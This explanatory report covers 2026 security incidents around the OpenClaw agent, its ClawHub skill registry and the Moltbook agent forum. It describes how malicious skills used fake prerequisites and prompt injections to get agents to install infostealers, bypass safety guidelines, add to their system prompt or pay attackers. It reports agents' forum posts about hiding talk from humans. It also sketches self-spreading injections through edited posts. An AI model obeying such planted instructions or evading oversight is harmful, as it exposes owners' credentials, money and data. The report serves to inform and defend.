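With the token, the script had administrator rights. It could turn off the approval prompts for risky commands, move the agent's commands out of the sandbox, and then run whatever the attacker wanted. According to depthfirst, the sequence took milliseconds after the page loaded, and the owner did not have to type or approve anything.

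depthfirst says the OpenClaw team fixed the problem quickly, and that someone else had independently reported the same bug. After the fix, the panel asks for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address. The Hacker News (2026) dates the repaired version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January, and Techzine to 29 January. The same version fixed two other flaws, one that let attackers run commands through the Mac app and one that let them escape the sandbox. depthfirst published its account on 1 February, when owners had had two or three days to update. Techzine reports that most of the instances that scanners identified were still running older versions.

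Even so, there is no documented case of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that, months after the fix, the flaw was still not in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's own review of OpenClaw classes attacks by malicious link as "demonstrated" rather than "realized". Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because private owners have no security team and an attack that takes milliseconds in a background window leaves little for them to see.

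On 3 February, another security company, HiddenLayer, demonstrated a takeover that didn't need a stolen token. According to MITRE, the attack used a web page with hidden text that imitated speaker markers, a trick that OpenClaw's filter is meant to block. The text got the model to run a script that added the attacker's instructions to the system prompt for later sessions. The attacker could then send the agent new instructions from a remote server.

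### A web page that guessed the password

By late February the gateway checked which site a WebSocket connection came from, but only in some cases. Oasis Security found a way around the check and named the flaw ClawJacked. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes three weaknesses that made the attack possible.

Every program that connects to the gateway declares what kind of program it is. The gateway checked the originating site only for programs that declared themselves to be the control panel or a web chat window. The developers had reasoned that command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser, so they didn't need checking. But a script on a web page could declare itself a command-line tool.

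The other two weaknesses come from the same assumption as O'Reilly's finding, that a connection from the same machine is the owner's. A new device normally needs the owner's approval to pair with the gateway, but the gateway approved local devices silently. It also limited password guesses to ten a minute, followed by a five-minute lockout, but exempted local connections.

A page open in one browser tab could therefore guess passwords as fast as the machine allowed, which was more than 300 a second in Oasis's laboratory tests. At that speed it could try the 100 most common passwords in under a second and a list of 100,000 in about five minutes. If the lockout had applied, the longer list would have taken about five weeks. The method works only against passwords people choose themselves, because a long random token would take too long to guess.

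Most browsers offered no protection either. Luz reports that Chrome and Edge had begun asking users for permission before a public web page could contact their own machine, but the prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt did cover them, but by default only for users who had chosen its strict privacy setting. Safari blocked such connections.

Once logged in, the attacker had almost the same powers as the owner and could read every conversation, send messages from the owner's accounts and give the agent new tasks. The gateway removed passwords and keys from the configuration it returned, but the attacker could still add scheduled jobs and edit the workspace files, including those that hold the agent's identity and memory. Updating the program might not undo these changes.

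OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw as high severity and, according to Luz, released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours of the report. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26. Luz describes only laboratory tests, not real attacks, and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* also reports only what the flaw could have allowed. As with CVE-2026-25253, an owner with a malicious page open in a browser tab would have had little chance of noticing an attack.

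### Malware that collected OpenClaw's files

Updating the gateway doesn't protect against malware already on the owner's computer, such as infostealers, which copy saved passwords, login cookies and other valuable files and send them to a criminal. Infostealers don't need to get past the gateway's login, because they read files directly from the disk with the permissions of whoever started them.

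TechTarget reports that researchers found many OpenClaw deployments storing credentials in plain text, so anyone who copies the file can use the credentials. Tech Jacks Solutions lists active infostealer campaigns against this credential storage. Xakep mentions infostealers that hunt for agents' "souls", evidently a reference to SOUL.md.

A stolen key for a model provider or an email service often works from any computer, so the thief no longer needs the owner's machine. The personality and memory files can describe the owner's work, family and habits in the owner's own words, which would help someone write a convincing scam message.

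Reports described this as a real criminal campaign, unlike CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked. They don't establish how many owners lost files. One source of such malware was ClawHub, where attackers had published skills that installed infostealers.

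## January to March 2026: malicious skills on ClawHub

A malicious skill is easier to write than a malicious software package, and in some ways harder to spot. An attacker who publishes a package on a registry such as npm has to get its code to run, sometimes inside a container that limits what it can reach. A malicious skill can consist entirely of plain-language instructions, such as a sentence telling the agent to copy a file to an outside address, because the agent already has the tools to do it.

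The agent follows these instructions with all the access its owner has given it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, points out that skills are not isolated from the agent's authority, so a malicious one can act through accounts the owner has logged in to. *ClawdPwned*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives examples of how a skill's publisher could use that access, such as harvesting credit card numbers or manipulating social media on a large scale.

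An agent may also install skills by itself. The security company Koi (2026) published its audit of ClawHub in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had set up. According to the audit, Alex was regularly installing new skills from the registry before anyone at Koi had asked who checked them.

### Who could publish

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone scanned the uploads. Many of the malicious commands were in plain text in the skill's first paragraph, where a reviewer would have seen them within seconds.

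Owners who didn't read a skill's files could judge it by its download count. In late January Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open control panels, showed that this count could be faked. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which offered to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to its count. According to The Stack, the skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. 404 Media reports that it only displayed a message telling them they had been hacked, "harmlessly". O'Reilly also uploaded an image file containing a script, which he used to take over the session of anyone who opened it on ClawHub.

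Three researchers at Cisco, Chang, Narajala and Habler, used the same skill to test OpenClaw. Their scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical and five of high severity. One critical problem was an instruction to run a command that silently sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. The other was a prompt injection meant to make the agent bypass its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. OpenClaw complied, and the researchers concluded that it "fails decisively".

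Their post describes the skill as intentionally malicious, although O'Reilly wrote it as a demonstration. The result still holds because the agent would have obeyed the same instructions from a thief. But testing one skill can't show how often others would succeed.

### A malicious skill, step by step

The clearest account of a real attack is *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026), published by the password-manager company 1Password. It describes a "Twitter" skill that was the most downloaded on ClawHub when Meller found it. The skill's page had a description, an intended use and an overview, like any other.

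The overview began with a "required dependency" called openclaw-core, with installation steps for each operating system and links that looked like documentation. The links led to a page designed to get the agent to run a command. That command decoded scrambled text and ran the result, which fetched a script from the attacker's server. The script downloaded a program, removed the mark that macOS puts on files from the internet, and started the program. Gatekeeper, the Mac's built-in check on downloaded software, doesn't examine programs without that mark.

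Meller submitted the program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and the scan identified it as an infostealer. Such malware steals saved passwords, browser cookies, developer tokens, cloud credentials and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. A stolen cookie can let the thief into an account without the password.

Users of open-source software routinely install missing components first, so the request raised little suspicion. "Markdown is an installer," Meller writes, referring to the plain-text format of skills. An agent with a command line can carry out the step itself, and one without it can still do harm by telling its owner that the step is the standard way to install the skill.

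### ClawHavoc

Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills used much the same fake prerequisite as the Twitter skill. Windows users downloaded an archive containing a program that recorded their keystrokes. The archive was password-protected, so automated scanners couldn't open it. Mac users pasted a command that installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Hacker News links the focus on Macs to people having bought Mac minis for their agents.

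The attackers chose disguises that would appeal to people with money or a lot of email. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube tools and 17 as tools for Google's office programs. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 claimed to keep the owner's software up to date.

Some of the six skills outside the main campaign were harder to spot. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a line about 180 lines in gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the agent ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address.

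OpenSourceMalware dated a first group of 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a much larger group to 31 January–2 February. One account, hightower6eu, had published 354 skills, with almost 7,000 downloads in total. Downloads are easy to fake, and someone who downloaded a skill may not have run the command, so that total doesn't show how many people the attackers robbed. Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware gives a number of victims.

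### Why the counts differ

Published figures for malicious skills in February range from 76 to 1,184. Much of the difference comes from what each company counted.

The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, as of 5 February. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them and a critical one in 534. Even a critical flaw can be a careless mistake, such as a password left in the file, rather than a sign of malice. Snyk staff checked the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 malicious cases, according to the company's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. *Technical Report* (2026), a paper with the same figures, adds that at least eight confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when it was published.

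Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 skills, about 7%, handled credentials insecurely by design. Some made the agent pass a secret key through the model's context, according to ClawDocs' *Skill Verification*, an unofficial guide. This sends the key to the model provider even if no attacker is involved.

Counts of malicious skills also depend heavily on how many copies attackers upload. The account hightower6eu uploaded 28 versions of one auto-updater under slightly different names, and each counts as a separate skill. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) analysed more than 3,016 skills and attributes 314 malicious ones to this account. A registry in which 12% of the skills are malicious may therefore have only a few attackers.

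The highest count, 1,184 malicious packages, comes from the Chinese security company Antiy. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers tied these packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, with 677 from a single account. A total of 1,184 would be about 30% of the skills Snyk scanned on the same date, so Antiy probably included packages that ClawHub had already removed, or several versions of the same skill.

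| Source | Date in February | Count | Out of | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% | Malicious skills |
| VirusTotal | 2 | 314 | Over 3,016 | 10% | Malicious skills from one account |
| Snyk | 5 | 1,467 | 3,984 | 37% | Skills with any flaw |
| Snyk | 5 | 534 | 3,984 | 13% | Skills with a critical flaw |
| Snyk | Early | 76 | 3,984 | 2% | Malicious cases confirmed by hand |
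| Koi | 16 | 824 | Over 10,700 | Under 8% | Malicious skills, running total |

Koi later reported 824 malicious skills in a registry of over 10,700, which is just under 8%, although the figure has circulated as "about a fifth" of the registry. The registry had nearly quadrupled since Koi's earlier count, while the number of malicious skills had more than doubled.

The one-fifth figure may come from dividing 824 by the registry's 3,984 skills at the start of the month, which gives 21%. It may instead come from Bitdefender, another security company, which according to ClawDocs counted about 900 malicious skills out of roughly 4,500, or 20%. Unit 42 puts Bitdefender's share at about 17%.

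Cisco's post cites research that found a vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 agent skills. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) attributes the finding to Cisco itself. ClawHub had fewer than 3,000 skills when the post appeared, so most of the 31,000 must have come from elsewhere, and the 26% is not a rate for ClawHub.

Several of these companies were also promoting their own scanners. Cisco announced one in the same post as its test, and Koi ended its audit by recommending a skill that checks other skills. This gave them an incentive to describe the danger in strong terms, but Koi, VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware each found hundreds of near-identical uploads.

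### Reporting and scanning

Steinberger's first fix let signed-in users report skills. ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. This could work against a single bad skill that many people noticed, but it was poorly suited to bulk uploads. Hiding all 354 of hightower6eu's skills this way would have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 users.

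In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub packs each skill into a single file and calculates a fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. If VirusTotal doesn't already have an analysis for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploads the file. One of Google's Gemini models then reads the instructions and scripts and describes what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

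The model can catch malicious skills that antivirus engines miss, because those engines look mainly for known harmful code. VirusTotal gives the example of a "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu that no engine flagged. Its file contained almost no code, only instructions to download and run a program from elsewhere. The model flagged the skill because of those instructions.

Even so, a model that reads instructions has to judge intent from prose. An instruction to fetch data from a website is normal in a weather skill, and an attacker can put the harmful part on the website. Unit 42 notes that attackers used text-sharing sites this way, which let them change the attack without changing the published skill. Rescanning the skill won't reveal the change unless the scanner also follows the link. According to one of ClawHub's audit pages, ClawScan, the registry's own scanner, reviews a skill's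 files and metadata but doesn't run the skill.

Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May, after scanning had begun, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two appeared on 17 May and used the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc almost unchanged. ClawHub had given one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third, omnicogg, hid its command at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports over 5,000 downloads of the skill in less than three weeks. JFrog disclosed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, when VirusTotal still rated it clean.

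The remaining two worked without installing malware. One posed as a financial adviser and had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question about money. It told the agent to always use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the operator planned to buy first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

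According to IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026), in June the registry also added a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA and a card for each skill stating what it does, who published it and where it came from. ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's description.

### When the model is the last defence

If a malicious skill gets past the scanners and the owner doesn't read it, the remaining protection is that the model may refuse to follow it. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such refusals hold up against an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording.

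VeriGrey adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. A "grey-box" fuzzer also observes what happens inside the program, keeps the inputs that cause something new and alters those further. It usually tracks which parts of the code run, but this is of little use with an agent, because the same code can run whether the model chooses a harmless action or a dangerous one. VeriGrey therefore records the sequence of tools the agent uses. It also rewrites the malicious instruction so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the user's task, since a model can more easily ignore an instruction unrelated to it.

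On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, VeriGrey running with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 33% more effective at finding weaknesses than a method that didn't observe the tools. For OpenClaw, the researchers added a second agent that conversed with the one under test and altered the attack as needed. Starting from ten malicious skills, VeriGrey found variants that worked for all ten when OpenClaw ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and for nine when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

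These figures are far worse than the 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest, but the contest figure is the share of attempts that worked, while VeriGrey's is the share of skills for which a search eventually found a working version. VeriGrey tested only ten skills, but its search is closer to what a determined attacker would do, because anyone can install OpenClaw and rewrite a skill until it works on their own copy.

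### The project's reply

OpenSourceMalware says it contacted Steinberger and the ClawHub administrators several times by email and social media before he answered one of its posts. It called his answer "a stunning acknowledgement" and concluded that the team wasn't going to remove the skills. According to its list, ClawHub had by then deleted the hightower6eu account, but most of the skills were still available in the project's GitHub repository, so an owner who checked only the registry's website could have thought the problem was solved.

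The announcement of the VirusTotal partnership was more candid. Steinberger signed it with Bernardo Quintero of VirusTotal and O'Reilly, whom the project had made its lead security adviser. They called scanning "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that virus signatures wouldn't catch a skill that uses natural language to direct an agent. They told owners that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe and advised them to start with publishers they trust.

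In May, however, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* still described ClawHub as "open to publishing". OpenClaw's rules allow it to hide listings, block downloads and ban offenders, but according to the documentation, ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's skills, and sends reports of flaws in them to their publishers. Meller compared running a skill registry to operating an app store, and argued that the operator should review the most popular skills itself and put obstacles in front of outside links and installation steps.

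## 28 January to February 2026: Moltbook opens, goes viral and leaks its database

Moltbook also reached agents as a skill, but it came from the forum's website instead of ClawHub. Owners sent their agent a link to a file on the site, and the agent installed it.

Matt Schlicht, who runs Octane AI, started Moltbook on a new Mac mini. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he installed OpenClaw, named his agent Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and described to it a Reddit-like site where only agents could post directly. He wanted the agent to do more than answer his emails. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his aim of giving bots a place to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

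The site opened on 28 January. Schlicht said publicly that he hadn't written a single line of its code. This is called vibe coding, where an AI writes software from plain-language requests and people read little or none of the result. He then put the agent in charge of the site. "I have no idea what he's doing," Schlicht told NBC News, according to Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*.

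### How an agent joined

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. Votes add to an account's karma, a public score that serves as its reputation. People are "welcome to observe", according to the front page.

To sign an agent up, its owner sent it one sentence telling it to read the skill file on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions. Willison (2026) described the file on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file began with commands that downloaded the skill, a heartbeat checklist, instructions for private messages and a small description file to the owner's machine. Further commands let the agent register an account, read the site, post, comment and create new submolts.

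The agent then sent its owner a claim link. To show that the agent was theirs, the owner confirmed an email address and published a post on X, the "claim tweet". The tweet connected the account to a person, but it couldn't show whether that person or a language model wrote the account's posts. Registration took a single request to the site, with no login, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026).

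A later instruction in the skill file was to add an entry to the agent's HEARTBEAT.md checklist. Under this entry, once enough time had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a second checklist from Moltbook's server, follow it and note the time. Following the second checklist, the agent would read the feed and might comment or write a post. Other passages encouraged it to take part, with lines such as "be the friend who shows up".

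Agents fetched a new copy of the checklist on each visit, so Moltbook could change what they did by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes between 31 January and about 1 March. In the last, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because it had been a while. Posts per day fell by 48%.

Willison saw this danger on the site's third day and hoped that the owner of moltbook.com would never turn on its users or have the site compromised. An attacker who controlled the checklist wouldn't need to hide an instruction in an email or a web page, because each agent was already set up, through its user's heartbeat file, to obey whatever the server sent.

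### Thirty minutes or four hours

Reports differ on whether agents visited the site every 30 minutes or every four hours, but Moltbook changed its instructions during the first two weeks. The version Willison copied on 30 January required agents to check in when at least four hours had passed. Moltbook cut this to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to archived files studied by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

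That doesn't explain why Schlicht was already saying in January that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes. He may have been referring to OpenClaw's own heartbeat, which ran every half hour. At launch, an agent's instructions had it visit Moltbook at most six times a day, however often it woke. From 5 February it could visit at every heartbeat.

Both intervals come from the site's instructions. Agents may have visited less often, because some woke only once an hour and any owner could slow the heartbeat or switch it off.

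### What appeared on the site

Many of the posts were practical. In the submolt m/todayilearned, an agent explained how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone and linked to a set-up guide that Willison found really useful. The post also gave the owner's first name, the model of his phone and the subjects of the videos in his TikTok feed. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* noted a post in which another agent asked how others handled newsletter digests for their owners. In Willison's favourite post, an agent reported garbled output whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's copy protection. The agent appeared to have run into Anthropic's content filter.

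Other submolts were more playful. Agents in m/blesstheirhearts shared affectionate complaints about their owners, and DW found a post in m/general announcing a "Machine Only Comedy Night" for roasting humans.

The stranger posts drew most of the press coverage. One person's agent created a religion called Crustafarianism, based on OpenClaw's lobster mascot, and built a website for it. According to Huamani, it had five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Other posts were manifestos against humanity, and the phrase "total purge" in the headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* came from one of them. Fortune's (2026) profile of Schlicht quoted a gentler message to human readers: "We are not scary. We are just building."

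Posts about hiding conversations from humans caused the most alarm. Platformer describes one in which an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and says other agents then proposed a private language that only agents would use. Reason (2026) collected some of the reactions, including a New York Post headline that bots were plotting humanity's downfall.

The agents could already message each other privately, so a new language would have added little. The files they downloaded on joining included instructions for direct messages, and by 31 January the site's database held 4,060 private conversations between agents.

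The models' training data could explain both the religion and the plotting. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that models are trained on a great many Reddit posts and much science fiction about AI, so a model asked to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Fortune (2026), in an article on the supposed secret language, applied the same reasoning to the requests for privacy. People on forums constantly ask to move a conversation to private messages, and the training data includes those requests. An agent following the checklist by itself could have written any of these posts without a plan or any deception by its owner.

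### The token and the reactions

A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the site. Its price rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours, climbing faster after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account. A new token can start at a tiny fraction of a cent, so this percentage doesn't show how much money went into it.

Cryptocurrency promotion also soon filled much of the forum. On 14 February the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in m/general, the largest submolt. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 40.5% of the posts there as being about cryptocurrency in the days before that instruction, and more than half by the end of the month.

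In Moltbook's most famous endorsement, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast. Karpathy posted the remark with screenshots of an agent forum post calling for places where agents could talk without humans watching. Elon Musk described the site as the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

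Karpathy soon wrote a second post, which Roytburg (2026) quotes at length in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*. He called the situation "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their computers. He had tried it only in an isolated environment and wrote that "even then I was scared". The post was mainly a warning about the danger to owners' machines and data. The retreat from his earlier enthusiasm that Huamani describes was only partial, since Karpathy still considered it unprecedented for more than 150,000 agents to be connected in this way, as The Common Reader notes.

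Willison's title called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, but three days later the New York Times quoted him as saying that most of it was "complete slop". The two views are compatible, because the bots' talk impressed him less than the agents' growing abilities and how much people wanted such an assistant. He explained on his blog that the newspaper had planned to write that the bots' talk "intrigued" him, and that he asked for "entertained" instead because he had seen chatbots play out such scenes before.

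Sam Altman similarly said at a Cisco conference on 3 February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought OpenClaw itself was the problem and called it "basically a weaponized aerosol".

### Who was writing the posts

Moltbook's appeal depended on the belief that the agents were talking among themselves. Wired reporter Reece Rogers tested this by copying the commands from the agents' instructions and running them himself, and the site accepted his posts as an agent's. He didn't have to break in, because Moltbook received posts as ordinary web requests and had no way to check whether a model or a person had sent them.

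Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, examined the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Reason, the post suggesting that agents create their own language came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for AIs to message each other.

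Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review traced the post Karpathy shared to a human pretending to be a bot. The Verge also found that several of the site's best-known accounts belonged to people with something to promote.

Stewart's sample is small and covers only one topic. He chose the screenshots because they had gone viral, and a marketer's posts are more likely to go viral than an agent's account of newsletter digests. His finding undermines the specific evidence that agents were plotting in secret, but it can't show what proportion of all posts came from people. Stewart told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and text that an AI wrote on a subject its owner chose.

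That last kind is especially hard to identify. An owner who tells an agent to found a religion and an owner who lets the heartbeat run may both get a post about lobsters, and the account, writing style and server request could be the same. Researchers later tried to tell the two cases apart by the timing of the posts.

An agent that posted without its owner asking still had limited independence. Its owner had installed the skill and usually given it a personality, and the site's checklist had prompted it to post. The model chose the words and sometimes the subject.

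### A puzzle to keep people out

In February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block humans instead of automated programs. When an account submits a post, the site replies with a lobster-themed maths problem in deliberately garbled text. A language model can decipher the text within the short time limit, but a person would struggle to.

A person can still write the post and pass the puzzle with a script that sends the maths to a model and returns its answer. The puzzle also can't detect an owner who tells a real agent what to say. At least one of the marketers behind the private-language posts had used a bot, which would have passed.

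Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, when it first appeared in the archived skill file. The site was probably checking posts before then, because a news report had described the puzzle a week earlier and 60.3% of posts in the preceding week already had "verified" status.

After the change, posts had to pass the puzzle before they became publicly visible. The share of verified posts dropped to 27.6% over the next week, and 66.8% were still pending. Meanwhile, the number of posts per day rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook had loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so these figures can't isolate the puzzle's effect, but they give no sign that it kept spammers away.

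### The open database

Before Moltbook added the puzzle, outsiders had shown that they could post as any agent on the site. A single missing protection in the site's database made this possible, as *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains in detail.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. Supabase lets a web page query the database directly from a visitor's browser, using a key that identifies the project. Supabase designed this kind of key to be public, since it has to be in the code that the browser downloads, where anyone who looks can find it.

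This is safe only with row-level security, database rules that decide which records each visitor may read or change. With suitable rules, a stranger with the public key could read the forum's posts but not the table of account tokens. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key on its front page gave everyone administrator-like access to read and write all its tables.

Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. As a test, they queried the database for the names and tokens of a few agents. It returned the tokens of Moltbook's most popular accounts, where a protected database would have returned an error or an empty list. The researchers then requested tables that didn't exist, and the error messages included the names of real ones. In all, they found about 4.75 million exposed records.

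These included 1.5 million account tokens, which work like passwords. Anyone holding an agent's token could post and send messages under its name. 404 Media reported that the flaw let anyone take control of the site's agents and post whatever they wanted. This control was limited to the agents' Moltbook accounts, and a token didn't let anyone access the owner's computer or run commands on it.

The database also held about 35,000 email addresses according to Wiz, or 30,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Wiz's total is hard to reconstruct, because one table listed more than 17,000 owners and another held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product, which together would make over 46,000. Either many owners' records had no address or many people appeared in both tables.

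The 4,060 private conversations were unencrypted. In some of them, agents had shared passwords or keys for other services, including plaintext OpenAI keys in a working format. A mistake in Moltbook's database could therefore cost an agent's owner money at an unrelated company. The owner might not know the key had been shared, because the agent could have shared it during a heartbeat.

Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook's maintainer fixed it in stages.

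| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing row-level security |
| 23:29 | First fix protects the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Second fix protects private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Third fix blocks these changes |
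| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 sign-up addresses |
| 01:00 | Final fix protects all remaining tables |

The repair took just under three hours from the report. Strangers could still edit posts for 75 minutes after the account tokens were secured, because the first fix covered only the sensitive tables. Posts were meant to be publicly readable, so read access didn't look wrong, but write access is a separate setting and was still open. Wiz confirmed this by replacing the text of a live post with a test notice. The third fix then prevented the researchers from restoring the original, and Moltbook deleted the notice a few hours later.

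Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open control panels, discovered the database problem independently. 404 Media published the first report on 31 January, two days before Wiz released its own. Moltbook went offline for a time and reset every agent's token, which made any stolen copies useless.

Wiz doesn't mention any sign that someone else had already used the key, but the site had been public for three days, and the key worked for anyone who found it. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, said his company had found the same fault in many other vibe-coded apps (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). An experienced developer can make this mistake too, but Schlicht's method made it less likely that anyone would notice, because nobody had read the code or checked the settings before the site went viral.

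### How many people were behind 1.5 million agents

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, and the database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz published that ratio, which many news reports repeated, and concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

One of those humans may have been Nagli. Huamani reports that Nagli had his own AI agent register a million users on Moltbook. Excluding those would leave 500,000 accounts, or about 29 per owner. Nolan writes only that Nagli *could* register a million agents in minutes when he tested the site. Wiz's report says that anyone could register millions with a simple loop because there was no rate limit, but it doesn't say that Nagli did so.

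The site's public counter helps to settle whether Nagli's accounts were part of the 1.5 million. Willison saw 32,912 agents on Friday 30 January. By late Saturday morning, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the counter showed 1,361,208. The number of agents grew 41-fold in about a day while posts and comments each grew roughly tenfold, which suggests somebody was registering accounts in bulk without using them. From Saturday morning to the following Thursday the total rose by only about 240,000, to just over 1.6 million, so a million new accounts can't have arrived in that time unless the site was also deleting others. If Huamani is right, Nagli's million were almost certainly in Wiz's figure, and 29 to 1 is the better ratio.

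Neither ratio describes a typical owner, because an average of 29 could come from a few people with huge numbers of accounts and thousands with one each. Many accounts may also have had no owner, since an agent could register without anyone claiming it. On 6 June, Moltbook's front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which owners had verified 206,839, or 7%.

The number of accounts that posted gives a better idea of the forum's size. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 over the 40 days to 9 March, less than a tenth of the number registered by the end of the first weekend. Bulk registration could also have inflated karma scores. One account in the records Wiz published had 502,223 karma and 18 followers, and its karma is more likely to have come from scripted votes than from genuine ones.

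### Why write access was worse than the leak

The leak exposed tokens, which Moltbook could replace, and personal data, which nobody could make private again. Exposing this data did not change how agents behaved, but write access to posts could, because agents with access to their owners' files and accounts were loading those posts into the model's context.

An attacker could have chosen a popular post by a well-known account and replaced its text with a prompt injection. The name and karma beside it would have stayed the same. Agents would have read the new version on their next visit, which could be four hours later under the schedule at the time. Many owners would have been asleep or at work, and no message in their chat would have alerted them.

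Moltbook also completed Willison's lethal trifecta for any agent with private data, because it exposed the agent to strangers' text and gave it a public place to write. An attacker could inject an instruction to publish the agent's MEMORY.md file as a comment, then read it on the forum. The attacker could also tell the agent to repeat the instruction in a new post, so the instruction might spread from one edited post to agent after agent.

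At most, tens of thousands of agents could plausibly have picked up such instructions that weekend, and some of their models would have refused to follow them. Roytburg writes that "potentially millions of agents" could have done so, which is very unlikely because most registered accounts never posted and many probably had no working agent behind them. Wiz does not report being able to alter the checklist that agents fetched from the server. Changing that file would have been more dangerous than changing a post, since agents had instructions to follow it.

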